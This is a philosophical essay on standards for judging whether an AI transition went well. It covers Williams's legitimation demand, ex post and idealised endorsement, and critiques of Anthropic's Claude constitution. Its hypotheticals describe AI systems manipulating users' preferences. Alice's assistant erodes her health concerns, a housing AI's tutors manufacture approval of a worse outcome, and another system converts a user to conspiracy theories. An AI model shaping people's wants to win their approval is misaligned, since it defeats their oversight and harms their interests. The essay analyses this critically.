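Alice's assistant exposes another gap in Ammann's account. If the ability to correct course requires only that Alice could stop the process if she wanted to, the assistant passes, because it never resists her. If it requires that people keep their original reasons for stopping, Daniel fails, because by the end he no longer finds jazz boring. It is better to separate the cases by what each person knew. Daniel went to concerts in order to change, while Alice had no idea that the assistant was wearing down her worries. To work, Ammann's account probably has to require that people know about the process while it is happening.

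A thought experiment popular among writers on AI safety suggests that knowledge is not enough either. Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 per cent more willing to commit murder. He could do a great deal of good with the money, so he accepts. By the next offer, he minds murder slightly less. He makes every choice himself, knows what each pill does, and can stop after any of them, yet he may become someone the original Gandhi would have abhorred. He could protect himself by signing a contract that limits him to three pills, but the later Gandhi would object to it, much as a hungry Alice objects to her earlier instructions.

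Ammann also warns of the opposite risk, that AI systems might prevent legitimate changes. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which putting a value into explicit terms narrows people's attention. A school that grades its pupils starts to notice what the grades measure and overlook curiosity, and then has trouble noticing the omission. AI could make this worse. A human recruiter may realise halfway through a pile of applications that the firm needs a different sort of person, but a system that optimises for the firm's existing criteria will by default never discover this. Likewise, someone who asks an assistant to suggest a hobby may get only hobbies that suit his existing tastes, and so never have an experience like Daniel's at the concert.

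She considers this a real harm, partly because people have often been wrong about what is valuable and need room to change their minds. She would therefore rate a system poorly if it kept everyone's preferences unchanged, even though it would rate well by people's initial preferences.

Ammann's standard also rules out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

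### A power that has taught people to accept it

The best-known test of whether a *power* is legitimate despite having shaped people's opinion of it comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) reconstructs and criticises his theory. For Williams, the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A tyrant can secure order by terrorising everyone, but people who live in terror still have the problem that politics was supposed to solve. A state therefore owes each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power. Williams calls this the basic legitimation demand. Whether a justification is acceptable depends partly on whether it makes sense to people given their own society's values.

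A state could try to satisfy the demand by training its subjects to accept whatever justification it offers. Williams rules this out with the critical theory principle, under which acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He adds that someone has no reason to go on accepting a moral claim once she discovers that she accepts it *solely* because somebody's power led her to.

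Suppose that a country lets an AI system allocate housing, school places and benefits. The same system tutors the country's children and answers most of the public's questions. After twenty years, nine adults in ten call its authority rightful, because it allocates things more fairly than officials used to. The principle would apply as follows:

1. Identify the power. The system decides where people live and can withhold money from anyone who doesn't comply, so it can coerce people as well as influence them.
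2. State the justification, which is that the system is fairer than the officials were.
3. Check that the justification makes sense to the people subject to the power. They value fairness, so it does.
4. Trace the acceptance to its causes. Most people learned about the old officials from the system's own tutors, and when they have doubts they ask the system.
5. Look for support that doesn't depend on the system. If archives and outside auditors bear out the comparison, and people know this, then their acceptance rests partly on that. If nothing else supports it, the system's power is the only source.
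6. Discount any acceptance that has no other source. If hardly any remains, the system has not met the demand, even though nine in ten approve of it.

This result shows only that the approval is no evidence of fairness. The system may still be fair, since its tutors may have been telling the truth about the officials. The principle is valuable as a success standard because people's acceptance counts for less the more completely the system's own teaching explains it, so an AI cannot pass just by making people approve of it.

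However, the principle covers only *coercive* power, and Alice's assistant never forces her to do anything. A system could take over much of public life by being helpful and charming. A standard for the AI transition would need the broader wording of Williams's remark about "somebody's power".

Williams wanted the principle to expose domination that looks like agreement, which he called "more subtle forms of coercion". Aytac objects that it instead tests how people form their beliefs, specifically whether they trust a source on its own word. A person can fail that test without anyone dominating her.

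In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This creates a shared identity between the ruler and everyone else, and these insiders accept the ruler's claim to power out of loyalty. Their acceptance fails Williams's principle because the exercise of power produced it, but the ruler has not coerced them. Aytac compares them to a woman who hears that the police have arrested a violent man and becomes careless about other dangers. Police power has affected her judgement, but it would be odd to say that the police dominate her. The ruler may also share the insiders' bias, in which case the ruler is not keeping a clearer view from them. Aytac therefore proposes that acceptance should fail to count only if the power alone created it and is also exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it.

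That may be the right repair for a theory of state legitimacy, and Aytac offers it only as that. For judging the AI transition, it is too permissive. If the housing system favoured cities over villages, and city dwellers grew fond of it because of that, their fondness would count in its favour. Aytac also holds that domination by a state must originate in somebody's intention to dominate, whereas an AI system can shape preferences without anyone intending it. And if a developer's staff use the assistant and acquire the same new tastes as its customers, they have no clearer view than the customers do. People who ask whether a transition went well want to know whether public acceptance is good evidence that it did, and a test of how people formed their beliefs is suited to that. Aytac does establish that a society could have this kind of legitimacy without non-domination, or the reverse.

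Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, doubts that the principle works at all. The demand for a justification becomes trivial if a regime can produce the acceptance that satisfies it, and he thinks the principle does not reliably prevent this. He reads the principle as a test of whether people would still accept the regime without its force. A citizen whom the state indoctrinated as a child might have rejected the state without the indoctrination, or accepted it anyway, depending on how else her life had differed. Nothing settles which of these alternative lives is the right comparison, a problem that also affects the baselines used to measure AI influence. Newey thinks it doesn't help to ask what a reasonable and well-informed person would accept, because reasonable people disagree. He expects observers' own politics to determine whether they judge other people's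 acceptance to be genuine.

Newey adds that the principle may also rule out sound acceptance. States compel children to attend school, and schools teach habits of obedience in many lessons besides citizenship. He does not find it obvious that this invalidates what pupils come to accept, any more than compulsory science lessons invalidate their acceptance of Boyle's law.

Boyle's law also suggests a partial answer to him. A pupil who learned it under compulsion can test it with a syringe and a pressure gauge, so the school's power need not be her only reason for believing it. Williams himself asks whether people have "any independent ways of assessing the instructors' authority". That question can be answered by looking at the world as it is, without guessing what life someone would otherwise have led. The answer works less well for claims about what is fair or worth wanting, which can't be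 tested with instruments. And in a country where everyone consults the same AI system, that system may also supply the instructions for using the gauge.

### Votes, consent and deliberation

Elections, consent and public debate are the usual signs that a power is legitimate. All three start from what people want, so an AI system that shapes people's wants can decide the result without violating the procedure.

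The political scientist Lisa Disch denies that shaped preferences are in themselves a failure of democracy. Disch (2011), *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, begins with "the dilemma of democratic competence". Scholars expect a democracy to respond to what its citizens want, but their own research finds that individual preferences depend on context. Disch finds fault with this expectation rather than with the citizens. She argues that representatives help to form the preferences and constituencies they represent, so legitimacy cannot require them merely to pass on preferences that voters already had. In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she describes a tension between people's desire to control their representatives, which would turn them into mere delegates, and their desire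 for creative representatives who bring out things in the people they represent.

Her argument means that nobody can dismiss a vote just because an AI system influenced what the voters wanted. A councillor who persuades the town to want a tram has not cheated, and anyone who claims that an AI system cheats by doing the same needs a further argument.

Disch's own measure of legitimacy, which she calls reflexivity, may well support the further argument. It applies to the political system as a whole and is roughly the extent to which the system brings out objections to its own ways of representing people. The councillor has rivals who call the tram a waste of money, and everyone can see who is campaigning for what. If a single AI system drafts the campaign for the tram, the leaflets against it and the newspaper's summary of both, each document may look like ordinary politics, but the rivalry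 between them is no longer real. Counting complaints would also be a poor way to measure reflexivity, because a public that an AI system has made contented will not complain much.

Consent has a similar weakness, as Gandhi's pills show. Consent given in advance is more reliable because it is based on preferences the system has not yet influenced. Alice could agree on the first day to let the assistant change her tastes in vegetables but not her concern for her health. But people can agree in advance only to changes they can foresee, and children who grow up with AI tutors have no chance to consent before the tutors begin to influence them.

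Deliberation can do more, since it confronts people with objections they might not have thought of, but it depends on someone in the room holding a different view. A citizens' jury of twelve final Alices, who all hold the same view, could deliberate all weekend with balanced briefing papers and still choose to eat burgers.

### Procedures that certify procedures

If a vote counts only when the voters formed their preferences in an acceptable way, somebody has to certify that they did. Suppose the country with the housing system appoints a commission to do this. The commissioners went to the same schools as everyone else and put their questions to the same system, so somebody has to certify them too. This can continue forever, or it can become circular if the commission certifies the voters whose government appointed it. Otherwise, it has to end with something that people accept without certification.

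Newey calls the circular case a "power loop". An authority tries to legitimate itself to the people under its power, but the attempt is itself an exercise of that power, so it raises the same question it was meant to settle. Residents who ask the housing system whether they can trust it are in a power loop, even if its answer is good. A mathematical proof normally involves no such loop, because readers can check it without deferring to whoever wrote it. Newey concludes that people can always ask whether a legitimation inside a loop has failed, not that every such legitimation fails. He also concludes that people in political life keep raising this question and never finally decide it.

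The chain of justification could stop at a procedure that people adopted before AI systems had much influence over them, such as an existing constitution. If those people died before an AI was built, it cannot have shaped their votes. However, later citizens are then bound by rules written by people who knew nothing about AI, and they will need somebody to interpret those rules. The chain could also stop at a moral judgement, for instance that secretly drugging people is wrong whoever approves of it. This judgement may be correct, but the standard is then no longer purely procedural.

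Most working democracies avoid the problem in a third way, by having no final certifier. Courts review elections, journalists investigate judges, and voters replace the legislators who appoint judges. This works tolerably well because judges, journalists and voters tend to make different mistakes, so each group can catch the others'. AI threatens this arrangement if they all come to rely on the same system, because they may then make the same mistakes. The regress therefore matters less for a society with many independent sources of judgement than for one that depends on a single AI.

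### Features that an inspector could check

That suggests judging the conditions under which people form their preferences rather than their states of mind. An inspector could look for publicity, contestation, exit and multiple sources of advice without deciding whether anyone's preferences are authentic.

| Feature | What an inspector could check | How people could still end up like Alice |
|---|---|---|
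| Publicity | Whether users can find out what a system aims at and how it tries to influence them | They read the disclosure after they have stopped minding |
| Contestation | Whether a person who objects gets a review by people independent of the system, and whether reviews ever change anything | Hardly anyone objects |
| Exit | Whether people who leave keep their records, friends and public services | Leaving is easy but nobody wants to |
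| Plural advice | Whether advisers have different owners, training and incentives | Every adviser learns to soothe, because soothing sells |

The main advantage of these features is that none of them is an attitude. Whether a country has an independent appeal body, for example, doesn't depend on how people feel, so an AI system cannot meet this version of the standard just by changing people's attitudes.

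The features also protect people best when adopted early. On the first day, Alice still cared about her health. If she had learned from a notice that the assistant earned a higher score when it calmed her worries, she would probably have objected, and an appeal or a rival adviser could have helped her. The same notice would do little for Alice by the end. A country therefore needs these protections in place before a system has had years to influence its users.

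The problem in the table's last column also arose with the council that never overrules its buses. Inspectors can address it because they don't have to wait for a complaint. They can file unannounced test appeals. They can also give a random sample of users an adviser from another company for a month and see whether the users' wants change. But somebody has to decide how much ability to exit is enough when the housing system is the only source of housing, and people who are happy with the system may set that threshold very low.

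A harder problem is that, even if every feature works, an open society with rival advisers and busy appeal courts could argue its way, step by step, into a life that is lonely and unhealthy for most of its members. A strict proceduralist has to call that outcome legitimate. That is consistent, because Ammann distinguishes the legitimacy of a change from its goodness, and people often say that a fair election produced a terrible government. But few people would say such a transition had gone well. Procedural legitimacy is much more plausible as a necessary part of success than as the whole of it.

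### Fair processes and a company's constitution

Several proposals for governing AI already rest on procedure. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reject two common views, that AI systems should follow human intentions and that they should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both views give incomplete guidance for systems that serve many parties in many settings, and neglect the need for justification. They propose that AI systems follow principles chosen through fair processes for dealing with people's claims, because such principles can meet a standard of public justification. On this view, Alice's satisfaction would not settle whether her assistant behaved well. The process would still take her claims into account, but someone who has stopped caring about her health is unlikely to make a claim about it.

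Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that current training methods fall short of a fair process. They examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and "constitutional AI", in which developers train a model on written principles. In their view, none of these gives a system enough political legitimacy, or good enough grounds, for its outputs on questions where reasonable people disagree morally.

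The most detailed use of legitimacy by an AI company is in the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic tells Claude to consider process, accountability and transparency when someone tries to gain or use power. Process concerns whether the person uses methods widely recognised as fair, such as winning elections or building better products, or relies on fraud, coercion and deception. Accountability means being subject to courts, elections, a free press or other oversight. Transparency matters because secrecy is often a sign of an unfair process. Anthropic explains that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate attempts to take power, as soldiers, officials and citizens could, even if the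 request comes from Anthropic.

An outsider could check most of these. The constitution's test for manipulation instead treats an attempt to influence someone as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing it or expects the person to be upset to learn of it. The test would catch Alice's assistant in the first week, when she would have been upset, but might miss it a year later, because final Alice approves of the influence. The disclosure condition doesn't depend on her, but it does depend on what training has made Claude comfortable with. The test also covers only *attempts* to influence people, so it misses changes that a system causes by accident.

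Critics of Claude's constitution focus on who wrote it. When Anthropic, its business customers and users disagree about safety, the final say belongs to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object that one company drafts, applies and revises the document, with no outside body to contest its decisions and no enforceable rights for anyone else. They ask what a hospital that had built its work around Claude could do if the company changed the rules.

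The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that publishing a document does not make its authors answerable to the people it affects. He points out that Anthropic had already tried a more democratic approach in 2023, when it helped ask about a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative, to contribute principles for a model. The public's principles overlapped with the company's by roughly half, and a model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. He also notes, as do Klaassen and Schroeder, that Anthropic says models supplied to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution.

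Anthropic concedes some of this in the constitution. It limits the document to its general-access models and says it hopes to make its internal safeguards easier for outsiders to trust. Judged by its own three questions, the company does well on transparency but less well on accountability, because apart from government regulation, the checks it describes on its decisions are largely internal. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will agree with the constitution's reasoning, but by Williams's principle such agreement could not count in the constitution's favor, because the company uses the constitution to train Claude.

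### Legitimacy as public recognition

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that it is exercised rightfully. This sociological definition makes the test of changing people much harder to pass. He argues that good performance doesn't guarantee legitimacy. Social media, for example, gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules.

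He recommends three principles for regulators. "Integration" means that institutions that a society already treats as authoritative, such as legislatures and agencies, should make the important rules for AI. "Familiarity" means publishing rules and reasons in forms that people can learn and recognise. "Contestation" means that anyone affected can get an impartial second look, an explanation and a remedy.

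This is a sensible guide for regulators, because people are more likely to cooperate with rules they regard as rightful. As a standard of success, it has the same weakness as human control, because legitimacy in this sense consists in people's beliefs, and an AI system can change beliefs. A government could also produce such beliefs by much simpler means. Abiri reports a survey study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone, without rights or independent courts, made respondents in China regard policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect.

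Abiri calls one form of this danger "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes policies and holds consultations that constrain nothing. He expects legitimacy that rests on form alone to be fragile, especially in democracies, where people want explanations and a chance to object. That may be true of people now, but their expectations could change. Under the principle of familiarity, schools, companies and public bodies would teach people how AI systems work and which values they embody. Abiri asks that the lessons be non-promotional, but if AI systems did the teaching, they could also teach people to expect less explanation, and a bare rulebook might then satisfy them.

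## Approval after the fact

Fair procedures can lead to a society that most of its members find lonely and unhealthy. One way to avoid calling that a success is to use ex post endorsement as the standard. By this standard, the transition went well if the people who have lived through it approve of how it changed them.

The main attraction is that people often understand a change only after living through it. Daniel, who slept through a jazz concert and later came to love the music, could not have said beforehand what he stood to gain. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes her core preferences or goals (Stanford Encyclopedia, *Transformative Experience*). Someone who has never been in love can't judge in advance what falling in love would be worth to her. Sebo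 and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that this inability to judge in advance limits collective plans as well as individual ones. A country deciding how far to rely on AI may be in the same position, because none of its citizens has lived in the country it would become.

The standard also leaves the verdict to the people concerned. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, studies parents who justify a decision by predicting that their child will be glad of it. She sees advantages in this. Parents can use it even when reasonable people disagree about what is best, for instance about home schooling, and it makes them attend to the child's attitudes. They can also ask people who have lived a different life instead of having to imagine it. Similarly, a country that adopts AI late could ask the residents of one that adopted it early.

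### Consent that comes later

Philosophers developed the idea of later approval to justify paternalism, which *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter 1977) defines as coercive interference with someone mainly for her own welfare. Gerald Dworkin had suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the wisdom of it. Carter built a general theory on consent. According to a critical reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer 1979), the theory's central condition is that the person agreed beforehand, agrees afterwards, or is disposed to agree afterwards if someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information.

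John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows subsequent consent at its most convincing. A man is about to step onto the bridge and there is no time to warn him, so an officer grabs him. When the man learns that the bridge is unsafe, he doesn't mind having been grabbed. He wanted to stay alive all along, so his approval is good evidence that the officer served his wishes rather than changed them.

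Approval is weaker evidence when the interference has also changed the person's wishes. Carter already made an exception for this in her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974). She argues that paternalism is justified only if the person consents, or is disposed to consent once they have the facts. She holds that this is also sufficient, unless someone gained the consent by "warping" the person's preferences or it rests on missing information or a logical error. Without the exception for warping, brainwashing would be justified whenever it made the victim approve of it. But applying the exception requires a way to tell warping from ordinary influence, since every upbringing changes what a child wants.

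Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tries to show that objections to later consent apply equally to consent given in advance, which everyone accepts. For example, a surgeon could brainwash a patient into agreeing to tomorrow's operation, but nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. He argues that the value of consent depends on how it came about. Brainwashing, unlike a normal education, bypasses a person's reasoning. He leaves it to others to say exactly where to draw the line between the two.

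Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws a traveller's bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. The traveller can be glad it happened and still demand payment for his ruined belongings. In Chwang's view, consenting means not minding what the other person did, in the sense of giving up any claim against him. A survey after the transition would have to distinguish these attitudes. People might be glad of the medicines that AI systems discovered and still blame the developers for not asking them first.

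Carter's claim that consent is *necessary* is also open to doubt. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a man who condemns the officer for pulling him off the bridge. On its view, the rescue was still right if the officer did not know that the man would object, but his objection makes it wrong to stop him a second time. A person's later attitude is then mainly a guide to what others may do next. That would be useful for AI systems that people dislike, but it would not protect Alice, who never tells her assistant to stop.

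### Better off as judged by oneself

Lawyers and policymakers use a similar test. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) discuss the idea that a legal intervention succeeds if it makes people better off in their own view. The test respects people's judgement. It may also promote their welfare, because they are uniquely placed to know whether a choice made them better off. For example, a woman whose employer enrolled her in a pension at 25 can say at 65 whether she is glad of it.

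Paul and Sunstein argue that the test gives no single answer when a decision is transformative, because people might be happy either way. A woman who has children may be glad she did, but she might have been just as glad of a life without them, because each life would shape the person who judges it. Paul and Sunstein suggest that comparing welfare directly might break the tie, despite serious questions about whether such different lives can be measured on the same scale.

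The test therefore fails in some of the cases that made later approval attractive. Suppose citizens would approve of a heavily automated country after living in it for thirty years, but would also have approved of a lightly automated one if they had spent those years there instead. Their approval shows that both are bearable, but gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### The inference that fails

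Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a thought most people rely on. In her example, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. This seems to be good reasoning.

Harman discusses a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and never wish she had waited, so by the same reasoning she should have the baby now. Harman takes it as obvious that the girl should wait until she is older. More controversially, Harman makes the same point about parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that lets many deaf people perceive speech. If they decide against it, their child will probably grow up happy, with a character partly formed by deafness, and they will love her as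 she is and be glad of their choice. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway.

Later gladness is sometimes a mistake. A drug might make someone delighted with terrible decisions, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a wasted voyage had been worth the expense. Harman sets such cases aside because the young mother is different. She knows all the facts and may even grant that waiting would have been better overall, but she loves the child she has. She can reasonably prefer a world with that child in it.

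The fault must therefore lie in the step from the later preference to the earlier decision. Harman states the principle behind that step and calls it Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably believes two things:

1. In the future, she will reasonably prefer that something be so.
2. She will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or to evaluate them.

According to the principle, she should prefer it now. Harman accepts that both beliefs can be true of the girl but denies that the conclusion follows. A person's reasonable preferences depend partly on whom she loves and who she has become, and both change. The girl does not yet love the child, so she doesn't yet have the mother's reason for preferring that it exist. A similar principle may well hold for beliefs, because beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. If so, a better-informed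 later self is an authority on what to believe, though not always on what to want.

This also explains why the reasoning about the paper works. Harman should spend the evening working on the paper because the work will improve it, and she will be glad of the work for the same reason. Her future gladness is therefore evidence that the work will improve the paper. Such gladness is poor evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from attachment to someone or from an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. More intense gladness is not better evidence, either. Harman describes a mother of four, barely coping, who would be more intensely glad of a fifth child than of a prudent decision to stop, because prudence arouses weaker feelings than love does.

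The case closest to preference shaping is Harman's army recruit. He enjoys being lazy and challenging authority, but he knows that military service would make him tough and respectful, and that he would come to value those traits. Many people would count his later approval as a reason to enlist, but Harman does not. If an AI system made a population tougher, calmer or more sociable, people would probably approve afterwards in the same way.

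Harman's argument is about decisions made in advance, but it also applies to judging the transition afterwards. People who have lived through the transition might reasonably prefer the world they have, with their friends and children in it, even if another course would have been better in every way they should care about. A critic of the transition therefore doesn't have to claim that they were fooled. Harman thinks that parents can be glad of how their child turned out and still choose differently for another child. So a better survey question for a government to ask residents might be whether they would put another town through the same change, rather than whether they are glad of it. Their answers would depend less on attachment to their own lives, though an AI system could influence them too.

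### Deciding for somebody else

Harman mostly discusses people whose decisions will change themselves. Howard discusses changing other people, which is what AI systems and their developers do. One of her examples is a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who told television viewers that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it, but hardly anyone would conclude that the father was right.

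Howard compares this with a case from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers giving a patient shock therapy that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. The psychiatrist can justify the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is the treatment itself, so the justification is circular. But Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly, because all values have causes, and the patient may come to hold hers for reasons she can defend without mentioning the treatment.

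Her own diagnosis is that such reasoning looks at only one of the options. She proposes asking how the person would regard each course of action after living with it, and whether that attitude would be reasonable:

| Decision | Attitude if it goes ahead | Attitude if it doesn't | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Reasonably glad | Reasonable regret | Do the work |
| Breaking the son's legs | Glad, but perhaps only as a way of coping | Reasonably glad | Don't break them |
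| Giving the baby an implant | Reasonably glad | Reasonably glad | Attitudes don't settle it |
| Going to school, for a boy who is bored everywhere | Regret | Regret | Attitudes don't settle it |

The clown's gladness is suspect because it may be an adaptive preference, one he formed by adjusting to the options he had left. His father can see this in advance even if he thinks clowning is the best job there is. The method also doesn't require anyone to rank deaf and hearing lives. Howard rejects Harman's view that being deaf is worse, and thinks the parents have to decide on other grounds.

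Comparing both options makes the standard harder for an AI system to exploit. If a system can make people glad of whatever it does, they will be glad either way, so the comparison doesn't support what the system did. Unfortunately, it doesn't count against the system either. Alice is glad of her burgers, but she would presumably be glad of her salads if her assistant had kept encouraging her. Her gladness isn't clearly adaptive, since she can order a salad any night she likes.

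A company could also pass the comparison by making refusal unpleasant. If its system runs the town's buses, clinics and banks, people who refuse it will be miserable. They will regret refusing, and those who accepted will be glad they did. Neither group's attitude shows that the town is better off with the system.

### Producing the approval

Ex post endorsement has the same problem as human control in its most direct form, because whoever can produce the approval can meet the standard. To pass the control test by shaping preferences, an AI system has to change what people want and then let the outcome follow their new wishes. Under ex post endorsement, it only has to make people approve of what has already happened. Suppose a housing system moves thousands of families into smaller, damper flats, and its tutors and advisers then teach them to remember the move fondly. By this standard, the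 move is a failure before the teaching and a success after it, even though the flats are just as damp.

The same weakness appears wherever developers reward a system for a person's final opinion. People sometimes give high ratings to chatbot conversations that harmed them. Critics of subsequent consent also point out that a person may be struck by lightning before she can give it. Across a population, some people who suffered from the transition will have died by the time anyone asks, and a growing share of those who answer will never have known life before it.

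A defender could make the weaker claim that approval is only evidence that the transition went well. Harman sees gladness this way, and the position is reasonable. But the real standard would then be whatever approval is evidence of, such as health or freedom. Someone who wants approval itself to be the standard has to restrict which approval counts.

### Ignoring approval that the change produced

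One restriction is to ignore any approval that comes from the change itself, much as acceptance that a power has produced doesn't count under Williams's critical theory principle. This excludes the approval in the cases of Alice, whose contentment came from the assistant's soothing, and Rawls's psychiatrist. The man at the bridge still counts as approving, because his wish to live came before the change.

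Applied strictly, however, the rule means that good education can never count as a success. A woman who is grateful for her childhood piano lessons can hear what is good in a sonata because the lessons taught her to. Her approval comes from the change, so it doesn't count. Recovery from addiction can be ruled out as a success for the same reason. A former drinker may value his sober mornings only because treatment gave him some and taught him to notice them.

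Chwang's distinction allows a milder rule, which excludes approval only when the change bypassed the person's reasoning. The pianist's approval counts, since she can explain what she hears. The drinker's approval counts if he recovered by talking to a counsellor. If he recovered because a drug removed his craving, his approval may not count, even though the drug might be the better treatment. An AI system could use only arguments, choosing from thousands the ones most likely to work on a particular person. That person would be reasoning at every step, so their approval would count.

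Harman considers the suggestion that one can't justify an act by an attitude that exists only because of it, but she doubts that this dependence is the underlying fault. She replies that people may have reasonable aversions as well as reasonable attachments. If so, someone might wish she had not done the best thing if she did it, and be glad she had not done it if she refrained. Her preference would be the same whatever she did, yet it would still mislead her. Harman has no clear example of such an aversion and leaves open whether any exists.

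### Requiring approval that lasts and can change

Another restriction is to count approval only if it lasts for years and people can still withdraw it. This excludes the enthusiasm people feel in their first week with a flattering app. It also excludes the approval of the explorer who thinks he has made a discovery, because he will stop being glad when he learns the truth. Carter's requirement that consent not rest on ignorance has a similar effect.

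The restriction does not exclude final Alice if she knows the risks as well as she ever did. She can read the medical evidence every year, agree with it and still choose to eat burgers. Nothing prevents her from changing her mind. A system that shapes people thoroughly may even get steadier approval from them than an honest teacher would.

People's approval of a good change can waver. A demanding history course might leave a student grateful one year and resentful the next, as she learns how many of her childhood beliefs were false. A man recovering from alcoholism may thank his clinic on most days and curse it whenever he craves a drink. If approval has to be steady, his treatment can't count as a success until the cravings stop, which may never happen.

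Counting only what the drinker thinks when he is calm may not resolve the conflict between his judgments, which Chwang discusses as the problem of vacillation. Chwang reports Joel Feinberg's view that the decision a person makes most voluntarily should prevail, then imagines a creature who happily wears a red hat all its life, except for five minutes of unusual clarity in which it finds the hat demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. It is not obvious that those five minutes should govern the rest of its life. Somebody also has to decide which moments are lucid, and the drinker may insist that he is most himself after drinking.

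### Requiring both selves to approve

The most demanding restriction requires approval from both the earlier and the later self. Alice's assistant fails because initial Alice would be horrified by what it did, and nobody needs to work out what caused her later contentment. An AI system would have to satisfy people it has not yet influenced, which makes it hard to meet the standard by changing them. Many good changes would still pass. A man who checks himself into a clinic and is thankful a year later has approved twice, as has an adult who enrols in evening classes and enjoys them.

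But the rule gives the earlier self a veto even when she is wrong. An eight-year-old who hates learning to read can block her own schooling, and a baby has no opinion to give. A drinker who refuses treatment can block his recovery, even if he would have been grateful for it later. Subsequent consent was supposed to help when prior consent is missing, as in Chwang's example of medical research in emergencies, where the patient may be unconscious. Requiring both kinds of consent rules out that use.

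A clinic might rely on the agreement the drinker signed on Sunday morning, before he started shouting to be let out. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that people can always revoke consent concerning their own bodies, and doubts that either prior or subsequent consent can keep the original consent valid once they try to revoke it. If that covers treatment, his signature doesn't entitle the clinic to continue over his protests.

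The rule also can't distinguish the drinker who refuses treatment from Bob, whom an AI system converts to conspiracy theories. Both men object to the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can make the influence in Bob's case seem desirable by changing the story while keeping its mathematical structure. A rule based only on who approved and when must judge both cases the same way, so if it forbids converting Bob, it also forbids treating the drinker.

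Sometimes no option satisfies the rule. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. His AI assistant could give him the motivation he lacks. If it does, his later self objects, and if it leaves him alone, he still wishes he were a poet, so he approves of neither choice. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no way of acting is best by the standards of every self the person could become.

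People asked for approval earlier also know less about what they are approving, which is the problem that made later approval attractive. A child born after a country's AI systems arrive cannot give earlier approval, just as she cannot give prior consent. Her parents could answer for her, but she will have grown up with the systems by the time she answers for her own children.

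## Approval under ideal reflection

Restricting whose approval counts, or when they must give it, still leaves the verdict to people whom an AI system can influence. A more radical fix replaces actual approval with idealised endorsement, the approval people would give if they were better informed and had reflected well. By this standard, the transition went well if people would approve of it under those conditions, whatever they think of it now.

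Suppose a diner orders soup without knowing that it contains nuts, to which she is allergic. If the waiter knows this and brings it anyway, he has followed her order but hasn't given her what she wanted. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why it is attractive to tie a person's good to her own motives. People like to think that their good depends on something in themselves, and the tie helps explain why they normally care about it. Idealised endorsement keeps this tie but allows that people can be wrong about what they want.

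### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version for AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a superintelligent system. He thought programmers who wrote their own moral principles into such a system would get some wrong, and that humanity might regret the result for ever. A later report with the same main title (Tarleton, 2010) describes the alternative as a system that discovers what goals people would want on reflection.

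Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to the whole of humanity and to much harder questions. Roughly, the system would do the following:

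1. Model people's minds in as much detail as the prediction needs.
2. Work out what each person would want if she knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
3. Work out what she would want if she thought for longer and more cleverly.
4. Take account of the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says that he is protecting others. The model shows that he is really acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Killing Steve is then not part of his volition.
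5. Let the modelled people develop together, since real people influence one another, sometimes for the better.
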